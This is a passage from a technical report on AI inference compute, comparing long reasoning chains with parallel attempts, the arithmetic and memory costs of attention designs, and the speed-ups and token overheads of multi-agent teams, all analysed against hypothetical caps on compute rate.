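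On this task, the exploring model always did better with one longer chain than with several shorter ones totaling the same number of tokens. Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters followed a similar pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped only after that. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further brought diminishing returns, and extra attempts became the better use of tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusions to this kind of task, which they designed to favor long chains.

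### Comparisons with equal budgets

Tests on ordinary problems give conflicting results, partly because researchers mean different things by "a long chain". The term can refer to one uninterrupted line of reasoning, reasoning that the software forces the model to continue, or a series of drafts in which the model revises its earlier work.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared revision with separate attempts for five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each method had the same total of 3, 6 or 9 blocks of up to 4,096 tokens. Revision scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with revision and 30.0% with separate attempts.

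The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of this gap. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens on the same competition, and their average chains were 11,500 to 18,600 tokens long. If Sharma and Chopra's models needed nearly that many, many of the separate attempts would have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, while the revised attempts could build on earlier work. The result is good evidence against splitting a budget into pieces too short to solve the problem, but weaker evidence about attempts that have enough room to finish. On the science questions, which took the reasoning models fewer tokens, revision usually won by less than five points.

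Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, allowed many more reasoning tokens for each attempt. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it and revise it if the check found a fault. They tested the model on 456 hard competition problems. They also used the model's own checks to rank the finished programs from separate attempts.

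| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One line of repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| One line of repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 separate lines of revision | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision did better than separate attempts at every budget, because each new draft could fix a specific fault in the last one. Revision stopped improving at about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 lines of reasoning side by side then added six points, but took 15 times as many tokens.

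The model's ability to check programs limited how much separate attempts helped. In an experiment with an earlier version, eight attempts included a correct program for 54% of problems. The model picked a correct one for 43% of problems when it checked each program once, and for 48% when it checked each one eight times. The line of revision is partly parallel, because the model runs eight checks of each draft at once, so it finishes sooner than a single 500,000-token chain would.

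Some commercial systems also combine several lines of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google began releasing in August 2025, as an example of spending more compute on a problem without lengthening any one line of reasoning.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can also reason for too long. The simplest test of this is budget forcing, in which the software blocks the token that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the model has to continue. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that accuracy kept rising somewhat as the software did this two, four and six times.

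Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the same method further and found that accuracy eventually falls. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. With a 16,000-token budget, voting among separate chains was up to 22% more accurate than one forced chain.

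Ghosal and colleagues suggest that forcing mainly makes the answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers and rewards both follow bell curves, and the average reward is highest when

**variance of the answers + variance of the reward = (distance between the two centers)²**

A model whose answers are usually far from the right one gains from more varied answers, up to a point. Beyond that point, the answers are so spread out that too few land near the right one. This fits the finding that answers become more varied as the chain gets longer, but the explanation may not apply to other ways of reasoning for longer. All three models tested were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and had already finished reasoning when the software told them to continue. A model trained to use long chains would more often continue because it still had something to work out.

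Hassid and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question, without forcing the models to continue, and compared the shortest chain of reasoning with the longest. For DeepSeek's 670-billion-parameter R1 model on competition mathematics, the shortest chains were right 83.3% of the time, randomly chosen chains 78.2%, and the longest 58.9%.

Long chains here may result from errors rather than cause them, since a model that has made a mistake often keeps backtracking. The shortest chains still averaged 12,750 tokens, and harder questions needed longer chains than easy ones. The result therefore justifies starting several attempts and stopping when the first few finish, but not giving every attempt a tight limit. Hassid and colleagues found that a vote among the first three attempts to finish was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote at every compute budget and up to 33% faster. *The Virtues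 of Brevity* (2025) also finds that taking the shortest answer matches or beats voting and uses less compute.

Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

**change = (1 − p) × r − p × d**

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if p is less than r/(r + d). For example, if it fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% gains 2.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 3.5.

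How often extra reasoning does harm depends on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer on tasks designed to elicit this effect, but not on standard arithmetic tests. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes harmful overthinking from the kind that only wastes tokens.

Most of these findings are compatible if a chain has a useful length that depends on the problem and the model. Below that length, extra attempts mostly fail in the same way, so it is better to use the tokens on a longer chain. Above it, separate attempts help more, provided the developer has a good way to choose among them.

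### Time and rate under a cap

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP to generate a million tokens. A hundred copies sharing the work would use 10^15 FLOP/s and finish in 200 seconds. A single copy would use only 10^13 FLOP/s, so lowering a 10^20 FLOP/s cap a thousandfold wouldn't slow it down. Running that copy at 750 tokens per second would cut its time from about 5.6 hours to 22 minutes.

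Separate attempts need a high rate only if there is a deadline, because the cap then limits how many can finish in time. Without a deadline, a single copy could make all hundred attempts one after another and would also finish in five and a half hours.

At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 50,000 attempts per second, or 4.3 billion a day. With a reliable verifier, a day of attempts gives a 99% chance of solving a problem that about one attempt in a billion solves. A cap of 10^17 FLOP/s allows 4.3 million attempts a day, so for the same chance, about one attempt in a million would have to succeed. Under the lower cap, the developer would need about a thousand days to have a 99% chance of solving the harder problem.

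Without a verifier, a rate cap has much less effect on any one problem. In Brown and colleagues' tests, selecting answers by voting or with reward models stopped improving at around 100 attempts. A hundred copies running at 50 tokens per second use a hundred-thousandth of a 10^20 FLOP/s cap.

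## How much arithmetic do long reasoning and long memory cost?

A single chain of a million tokens takes more arithmetic than a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each, because attention requires more arithmetic per token as the preceding text grows. With the attention design of Llama 3 70B, the single chain would take more than nine times as much. Some newer designs make the difference much smaller. However, developers chose many newer designs to save memory, and some of those save no arithmetic.

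### What attention adds to each token

Each layer of a model has multiple attention heads. For every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how relevant that earlier token is. The head then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values.

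In Llama 3 70B, each list has 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Comparing one query with one key therefore takes about 256 FLOP, and adding one value to the average takes another 256. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model 80 layers with 64 heads each, so every earlier token adds 512 × 64 × 80, or 2.6 million FLOP. Erdil uses the same count in general form:

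**FLOP per token = 2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length**

N is the number of active parameters. For Llama 3 70B, the weights take 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and attention takes another 2.6 million FLOP for each token of context. Attention therefore takes as much arithmetic as the weights when the context reaches about 53,000 tokens (1.4 × 10^11 ÷ 2.6 million). At 1,000 tokens, attention adds 2%.

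The crossover comes later in larger models because the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the layer's width, while attention arithmetic grows only in proportion to the width.

| Model | Attention FLOP per earlier token | Context length at which attention equals the weights | FLOP per token at 128,000 tokens, relative to the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 million | 31,000 | 5.2 |
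| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 million | 53,000 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8.3 million | 98,000 | 2.3 |

Over a chain of T tokens that starts from nothing, the average context length is T/2. If L is the crossover length, then

**FLOP for the whole chain = 2NT × (1 + T/2L)**

The second term grows with the square of T. For Llama 3 70B, attention adds 9% to the arithmetic for a chain of 10,000 tokens and doubles it for a chain of 107,000. A chain of a million tokens, far more than the model supports, would take 10.4 times as much arithmetic in total as the weights alone. The same formula applies to reading a text of T tokens.

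Even so, at the end of that million-token chain, a single copy writing 50 tokens per second would perform 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a millionth of the 10^20 cap. Attention has a larger effect on how many copies can run at once. At that speed, a cap on operations performed allows 14 million copies of Llama 3 70B if their contexts are short, 4.2 million at 128,000 tokens and about 720,000 at a million.

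### Designs that save memory and designs that save arithmetic

Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. This cuts the KV cache to an eighth of the 2.6 megabytes per token it would take if each of the 64 heads had its own set. The arithmetic stays the same, because each head still has its own query and compares it with every key.

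Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6 use, compresses the keys and values of all heads into a single list per layer, called a latent vector. Unpacking the whole cache for every new token would waste arithmetic, so the software folds the unpacking step into the model's other matrices, and each head works directly on the latent vector. In DeepSeek-V3, this makes the lists 512 numbers long instead of 128. Attention during decode then takes roughly three times as much arithmetic, according to Epoch AI, rather than four times, because the part of each key that encodes a token's position works differently. During prefill, the software usually unpacks the keys and values once for all the tokens, so the increase mostly affects decode.

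Three other approaches reduce the arithmetic:

- With sliding-window attention, a layer looks only at the most recent tokens, perhaps a few thousand, so the cost per token stops growing once the window is full.
- With linear attention, a layer merges each token into a table of fixed size instead of storing it separately. The cost per token is constant, but the table can't preserve every detail of a long text.
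- With sparse attention, a cheap search picks out the earlier tokens that look most relevant, and the full comparison covers only those.

The table applies some of these designs to a model the size and shape of Llama 3 70B, with a 16-bit cache and 128,000 tokens of context. The last column assumes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on operations performed.

| Attention design | Cache per copy | Attention FLOP per new token | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
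|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | 336 GB | 3.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 million |
| Grouped-query attention, as in Llama | 42 GB | 3.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 million |
| Latent attention with 512 numbers | 10 GB | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.3 million |
| Linear attention in three of every four layers | about 10 GB | about 8 × 10^10 | 8.9 million |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens in every layer | 1.3 GB | 1.1 × 10^10 | 13 million |

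A developer short of memory would choose latent attention over grouped-query attention, but a cap on operations would reverse that choice, because under it latent attention allows only about a third as many copies. A developer under such a cap could also use latent attention and store the unpacked keys and values, which brings the arithmetic back to the usual amount but takes far more memory. A cap on installed capacity changes the choice less, because chips count toward it even while they wait for memory.

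Developers are already moving toward designs that save both. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, which cuts the quadratic term by a factor of four. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones.

### A million tokens at almost constant cost

DeepSeek combined compression with sparse attention in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, then use a small "indexer" to score the merged entries and pass only the highest-scoring ones to the full attention step. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the merged entries. Every layer also attends to the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most.

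At a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic per token and 7% as much cache as V3.2.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) takes this further by letting layers share cache entries and, in some cases, the indexer's selections. The shared part of the cache, which covers the whole text, takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. Llama 3 70B would need about 330 gigabytes. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic per written token rises by a quarter, compared with 18-fold for Llama 3 70B's design.

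These figures depend on how one counts low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. V4's indexer works in 4 bits and scores entries from the whole text, so under a law that counted every operation equally, the arithmetic could rise more steeply with context length.

Under DeepSeek's way of counting, filling V4.1-Flash's million-token window would reduce the number of copies that could run under a cap by only a fifth. A regulator who expected the arithmetic attention requires to keep reasoning short would be assuming an older model design.

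### How reading time grows in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their attention designs, but outsiders can time their models. In late 2026, Epoch AI measured the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the start of the answer. For a long prompt, most of this delay should be prefill. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the delay should roughly follow the amount of arithmetic.

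Each prompt contained about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and an instruction to answer with just "OK". Epoch switched reasoning off. Every prompt began with the same roughly 2,050 tokens, which the provider had cached, because this made the Claude timings less erratic. A new 16-digit number followed, so that the provider couldn't reuse its work on the rest of the prompt. Epoch sent the requests one at a time in shuffled order so that changes in server load wouldn't look like an effect of prompt length.

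For each model, Epoch fitted the curve

**seconds to first token = α + βx + γx²**

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. If full attention contributes much to the time, γ should be clearly above zero.

| Model | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
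| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

(The intervals come from a related fit that also limits the influence of unusually slow requests.)

For all three OpenAI models, processing time clearly grows faster than linearly with prompt length. An extra 10,000 tokens takes Terra 0.07 seconds when the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and 0.22 seconds when it is a million. Sonnet 5 takes 0.13 seconds at either length. Opus 5 also looks close to linear, but its timings were so noisy that the uncertainty interval for its curvature includes Terra's value. Two other methods, which assume queueing can only add time, gave similar curves for the four models in Epoch's main comparison.

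At 850,000 tokens, the fits give about 11 seconds for both Terra and Sonnet 5, so a curve doesn't make a model slow at the lengths people can use today.

γ also varies among OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Sol has a γ of 11.7, similar to its predecessor's, but GPT-6.1 Sol has only 4.8. GPT-6.1 Sol is slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds versus 1.3) but faster at 850,000 (15.1 seconds versus 17.4). OpenAI may have changed the attention design, though timings alone can't confirm it.

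The ratio β/γ is the length at which the quadratic part takes as long as the linear part. If time were exactly proportional to arithmetic, the formula for a whole text would put this length at 107,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B. It is about 690,000 tokens for Terra, 1.1 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 million for GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that even the OpenAI models do much less attention arithmetic, relative to their other arithmetic, than Llama's design would require.

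That inference is rough because the timings don't directly measure the number of operations. A provider could assign more chips to long prompts, and chips may run attention more or less efficiently than the rest of the model. The timings also include network delays and queues. They cover only reading, so they don't show how the arithmetic needed for writing grows with context length.

### Fewer answers from longer inputs

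Long inputs reduce output even without the quadratic term, because the chips must process more text for each answer. Epoch AI applied its model of a rack serving Kimi K2.6 to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. In this calculation, each request produces 1,000 output tokens.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
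|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom. A factor of 16 comes from having 16 times as much input per output token. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from extra work per token, including attention arithmetic and larger caches. The chips read almost as many tokens per second at 25,000 tokens as at 8,000, so nearly all the loss in that range comes from the longer input.

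Kimi K2.6 uses latent attention in every layer. A model with a nearly constant cost per token, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, should lose little beyond the factor of 16. Agents have most of their input cached, so the bottom row is probably far too low for them.

### Small models with long chains

Attention also weakens the case for giving a small model more time to reason. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier comparisons overrated small models because they counted arithmetic but ignored the time chips spend reading the cache. They convert each byte of cache read into the number of operations the chip could have done in that time, and add this to the arithmetic. They leave out the time spent reading the weights, because all the requests in a large batch share it.

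By this measure, attention is 10 to 1,000 times as demanding as the weights once a chain of reasoning passes about 4,000 tokens. The effect is greatest in small models because their caches are large for their size. In the Qwen3 family, a model with twice the parameters needs only 1.18 times the cache. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache, nearly three times the size of its weights, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes.

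If resource use depended only on parameters and tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model could write about 24,000 tokens on the same inference budget that a 14-billion-parameter model needs to write 8,000. If reading the cache accounts for most of the resource use, the smaller model can write only about 9,000. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on equal budgets, even when those budgets were too small to solve 40% of the problems. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained from reasoning chains longer than 10,000 tokens. They conclude that a developer should move up to about 14 billion parameters before using more of the budget for longer reasoning or more attempts. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion.

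These results don't carry over directly to a cap on operations, because such a cap ignores the time spent reading memory. To show how much the method of counting matters, the table gives the length of the reasoning chain that Llama 3 8B could write with the resources Llama 3 70B uses to write 8,000 tokens.

| Cost counted | Tokens from the 8B model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the weights | 70,000 |
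| All arithmetic, including attention | 44,000 |
| Reading the cache | 12,600 |

The middle row applies under a cap on operations. The small model loses more than a third of its apparent advantage, but it can still write more than five times as many tokens. Under a cap on installed capacity, the small model's real allowance is closer to the bottom row.

Sparse attention makes small models competitive again. When Sadhukhan and colleagues let each token attend only to the most relevant earlier ones, accuracy rose by up to 60 percentage points at low compute budgets and by about 5 at high ones. Those gains assume perfect selection of the relevant tokens, which would take too much computation in practice. A practical version that selects whole blocks of text matched the accuracy of full attention with about a ninth of the resources. A sliding window alone, which restricts each token to the most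 recent text, worked much worse. The experiments covered competition mathematics and 50 programming problems, and used models trained with full attention.

### Keeping the cache

Suppose an agent running Llama 3 70B builds up 100,000 tokens in 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each. If the chips reprocess the whole text at every step, the session takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. If they keep the cache between steps, it takes 2.7 × 10^16, about a fortieth as much.

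Caching doesn't reduce the agent's accuracy, because the cache contains the same numbers the chips would otherwise recompute. But each new token still has to attend to the old ones, so the arithmetic per token grows as the text gets longer. Caching also works only if the earlier text stays exactly the same, because a change near the beginning alters every key and value that follows.

Caching also needs storage and a way to move the data. SemiAnalysis says operators send each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache, or copy the cache between machines. Short-lived sub-agents benefit less because they start with fresh contexts. SemiAnalysis' figure of more than 95% cached input comes from one kind of user. Its *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the benchmark replays sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose to share.

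Providers charge for cached text, though much less than for new text. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million cached tokens and $6.25 per million new tokens for Opus 5, and the price for new tokens includes storing them for five minutes. A request with 1,000 new tokens, 1,000 output tokens and 100,000 cached tokens costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 cached tokens it costs 48 cents, nearly all of it for the cached text.

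Some operators recompute part of a cache to save storage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a sliding window in each of its 40 layers, and each layer's entries depend on the window in the layer below. To rebuild the entries exactly, the model would have to reprocess 40 windows of text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that reprocessing one window approximates them with negligible loss of quality, so DeepSeek doesn't save them to disk. Under a cap on operations, a developer would have a reason to save them, since disk space doesn't count toward the cap.

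### Compaction and external memory

Compaction replaces the earlier text with a shorter summary. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this by default before the context reaches 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million. OpenAI charges twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output on requests longer than 272,000 tokens. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may be betting that agents rarely need a million tokens, or that the savings are worth some loss of performance.

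The savings can be large with full attention. Suppose Llama 3 70B writes a million tokens, and whenever its context reaches 50,000, it writes a 5,000-token summary and continues from that. Including the arithmetic to write and reread the summaries, the chain takes 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP. One unbroken chain would take 1.5 × 10^18, nearly six times as much. With compaction, the total also grows in proportion to the length of the chain instead of its square, so a developer can extend the reasoning indefinitely at a steady rate of compute. (The same method would get around a legal limit on context length.)

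The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. This doesn't matter for repeated squaring, because the next step needs only the current number and a count of the steps so far. But an agent debugging a large program may need the exact wording of an error message it saw 200,000 tokens ago, and it can't always predict which details it will need. Compaction also makes the old cache useless, so the chips have to process the summary as new text.

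With external memory, the agent saves notes or documents in files or a database and searches them when it needs something. Saved text requires no attention computation while it is outside the context, and it stays intact. But the agent has to search for the right thing, and it can't make connections to passages it never retrieves. Each search also takes time and adds tokens to the context.

Epoch argues that a model's attention design affects which memory method is worth using. If its fitted curves held at ten million tokens, more than nine times any length it tested, adding another 10,000 would take GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2 seconds and Sonnet 5 only 0.13. An agent whose total processing time grows almost linearly with context length could keep its whole history in context, while one whose time grows quadratically would have to summarize its history (compaction) and search external memory. Epoch didn't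 measure how much performance agents lose through either method.

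## How much faster can a team of copies finish a job than one agent?

Copies can attempt the same problem separately, without exchanging information, or they can divide a job, send each other results and combine the parts at the end. Dividing the job can let a team finish sooner than one agent, but most jobs have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and coordination takes extra tokens.

### The part that nobody can divide

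Suppose a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and n copies can split the rest evenly. If one copy would take a time of 1, the team takes s for the sequential part and (1 − s)/n for the rest, so

**speed-up from n copies = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)**

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the sequential part of a job limits how much parallel processors can speed it up. If 10% of the job is sequential, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 copies 9.9 times as fast. No number of copies gives more than a tenfold speed-up, because the sequential part alone takes a tenth of the original time.

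Higher serial speed shortens both the sequential and parallel parts of a job. If the model generates twice as many tokens per second, the job takes half as long, provided it isn't waiting for anything else. Suppose the model with 100 billion active parameters has a job of ten million tokens, a tenth of them sequential. One copy at 50 tokens per second takes 56 hours, a hundred copies at that speed take 6.1 hours, and one copy at 750 tokens per second takes 3.7 hours. The fast copy also performs only 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, while the hundred copies perform 10^15 when they are all working.

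Agents also wait for tests, web pages and experiments. Let w be the share of the time that one agent at standard speed spends waiting, s the share it spends on sequential thinking and p the share it spends on thinking that a team could divide. With n copies, each k times as fast,

**time = w + s/k + p/(kn)**

If w and s are both 10%, a hundred copies finish 4.8 times as fast as one, while one copy running a hundred times as fast finishes 9.2 times as fast. Waiting limits the benefit of speed just as sequential steps limit the benefit of copies. Copies have an advantage when they can wait at the same time, for example while each loads a different web page. That part of w shrinks as n grows, but a faster model wouldn't shorten it.

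### Teams that search

Searching for information suits a team because copies can look in different places at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents, each with its own context. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

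The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes another result from the post. Running three to five subagents in parallel, each using three or more tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, which is a tenfold speed-up. Dividing the thinking among five subagents could make the work at most five times faster, so the rest of the gain must have come from waiting for several searches at the same time.

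Part of the gain in accuracy came from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Its single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic doesn't report how well a single agent would have done with that many tokens.

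Moonshot AI trained a model to organize such teams itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the system, called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator creates subagents, gives them tasks and collects the results. According to Kimi's website, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents. Training changes only the orchestrator. Without extra rewards, an orchestrator may learn to do everything alone, or to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot therefore gave small rewards for creating subagents and for completed subtasks, then phased both out so that only the final result counted.

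To measure how long a job takes, Moonshot counts the steps on its longest path:

**critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)**

Suppose ten subagents work in parallel, with nine taking 10 steps each and the other taking 60. The orchestrator adds one step, so the stage takes 61. Adding subagents to help the nine saves no time, but splitting the 60-step task evenly between two subagents cuts the total to 31.

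On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its best score was also higher, at 79.0 compared with 72.7. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 4.5 would imply that about 14% of the job was sequential if the swarm used ten subagents, or 21% if it used a hundred. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4 and a single agent scored 60.6. But a single agent with software to manage its context scored 74.9, so most of the gain didn't require a team.

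Moonshot limited critical steps during training rather than total steps, which teaches the orchestrator to save time but not compute. A developer under a rate cap would need to save both.

Two later papers found that running many subagents at once doesn't guarantee a fast result. In *SwarmBench* (August 2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) warned that redundant subagents can inflate a common measure of speed-up, which divides the total work by the work on the longest path. A swarm that ran the same search ten times in parallel would appear to be ten times as fast. Moonshot's WideSearch result avoids this problem because it compares the swarm with an actual single agent.

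### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Under a cap on operations, a fair test gives the team and the single agent the same total compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to do this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, copies work separately and software joins their outputs.
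- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralized team, the copies debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the copies talk among themselves.

The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
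| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, working as a team lowered success by 0.3%. Teams did much better on financial analysis because the questions were easy to divide. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations.

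In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the last. A single agent built a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed for planning.

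A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the averages for teams of different sizes:

**total turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724**

For ten agents, this gives 157 turns, or about 16 per agent. A single agent needed fewer than half of those 16 turns for the whole task, so the team would probably finish later even with all ten working in parallel.

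These tasks were short, with an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. A job of several million tokens has more work to divide for each message sent. The formula also averages over very different kinds of team, and the largest team tested had nine agents, so we can't use it to predict how a thousand would perform.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. The newest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models now exceed 45% on many of the same tasks, so teams are more likely to help on jobs that are still hard for one agent.

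### What coordination costs in tokens

Every copy has to read enough about the job to do its part. Suppose the work itself takes a million tokens and can be divided perfectly among the copies, and each copy reads a 20,000-token brief and writes one 1,000-token report. The reports can go to a coordinator, or every copy can read all the other reports.

| Copies | Total tokens, reports to a coordinator | Total tokens, everyone reads every report |
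|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 1.3 million |
| 100 | 3.2 million | 13 million |

With a hundred copies and a coordinator, two million of the 3.2 million tokens come from rereading the same brief. Sharing one cache of the brief avoids most of that computation, but not the computation needed to read the reports. If every copy reads every report, total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of copies.

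In practice, teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026). Anthropic attributes this to repeated context, coordination messages and summaries for handing over work. Under a cap on operations, a developer whose teams used that many tokens would complete only a third to a tenth as many jobs per day as with single agents, even if each job finished sooner.

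*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how this overhead grows with team size. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications using a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, and tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose.

Wu and colleagues call eight agents the most efficient team size because token use per agent was low, but the whole team still used more tokens than one agent to build the same application. Their measure also leaves out the quality of the software and how long it took to write, so it doesn't show which team size is best overall.

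A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a team in which most messages go through a coordinator. This team used about as many tokens as existing systems but took longer to finish. A coordinator reduces the number of messages, but other agents may have to wait for it.

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. Course slides from UT Austin describe an experiment in which Anthropic had parallel agents write a C compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared record, so that the others would choose something else. This prevents duplicate work and uses almost no tokens. Combining the results is harder. Files that work separately can fail when combined, so the agents also have to test them together.

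Some of the overhead pays for better answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Checking still took a lot of compute. A centralized team had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, and a hybrid team had a fifth. (These ratios are hard to reconcile with the equal token budgets, unless the budgets left out some of the messages.)

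### Copies against speed in research

Forecasters face the same question on a larger scale when they estimate how much automated researchers would speed up AI development. Many use an idea that the economist Charles Jones included in a model of economic growth in 1995. People who do research at the same time partly duplicate one another's discoveries, so N researchers do less than N times as much useful work as one:

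**effective research effort = N^λ**

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Forecasters call the loss a parallelization penalty, or the "stepping on toes" effect.

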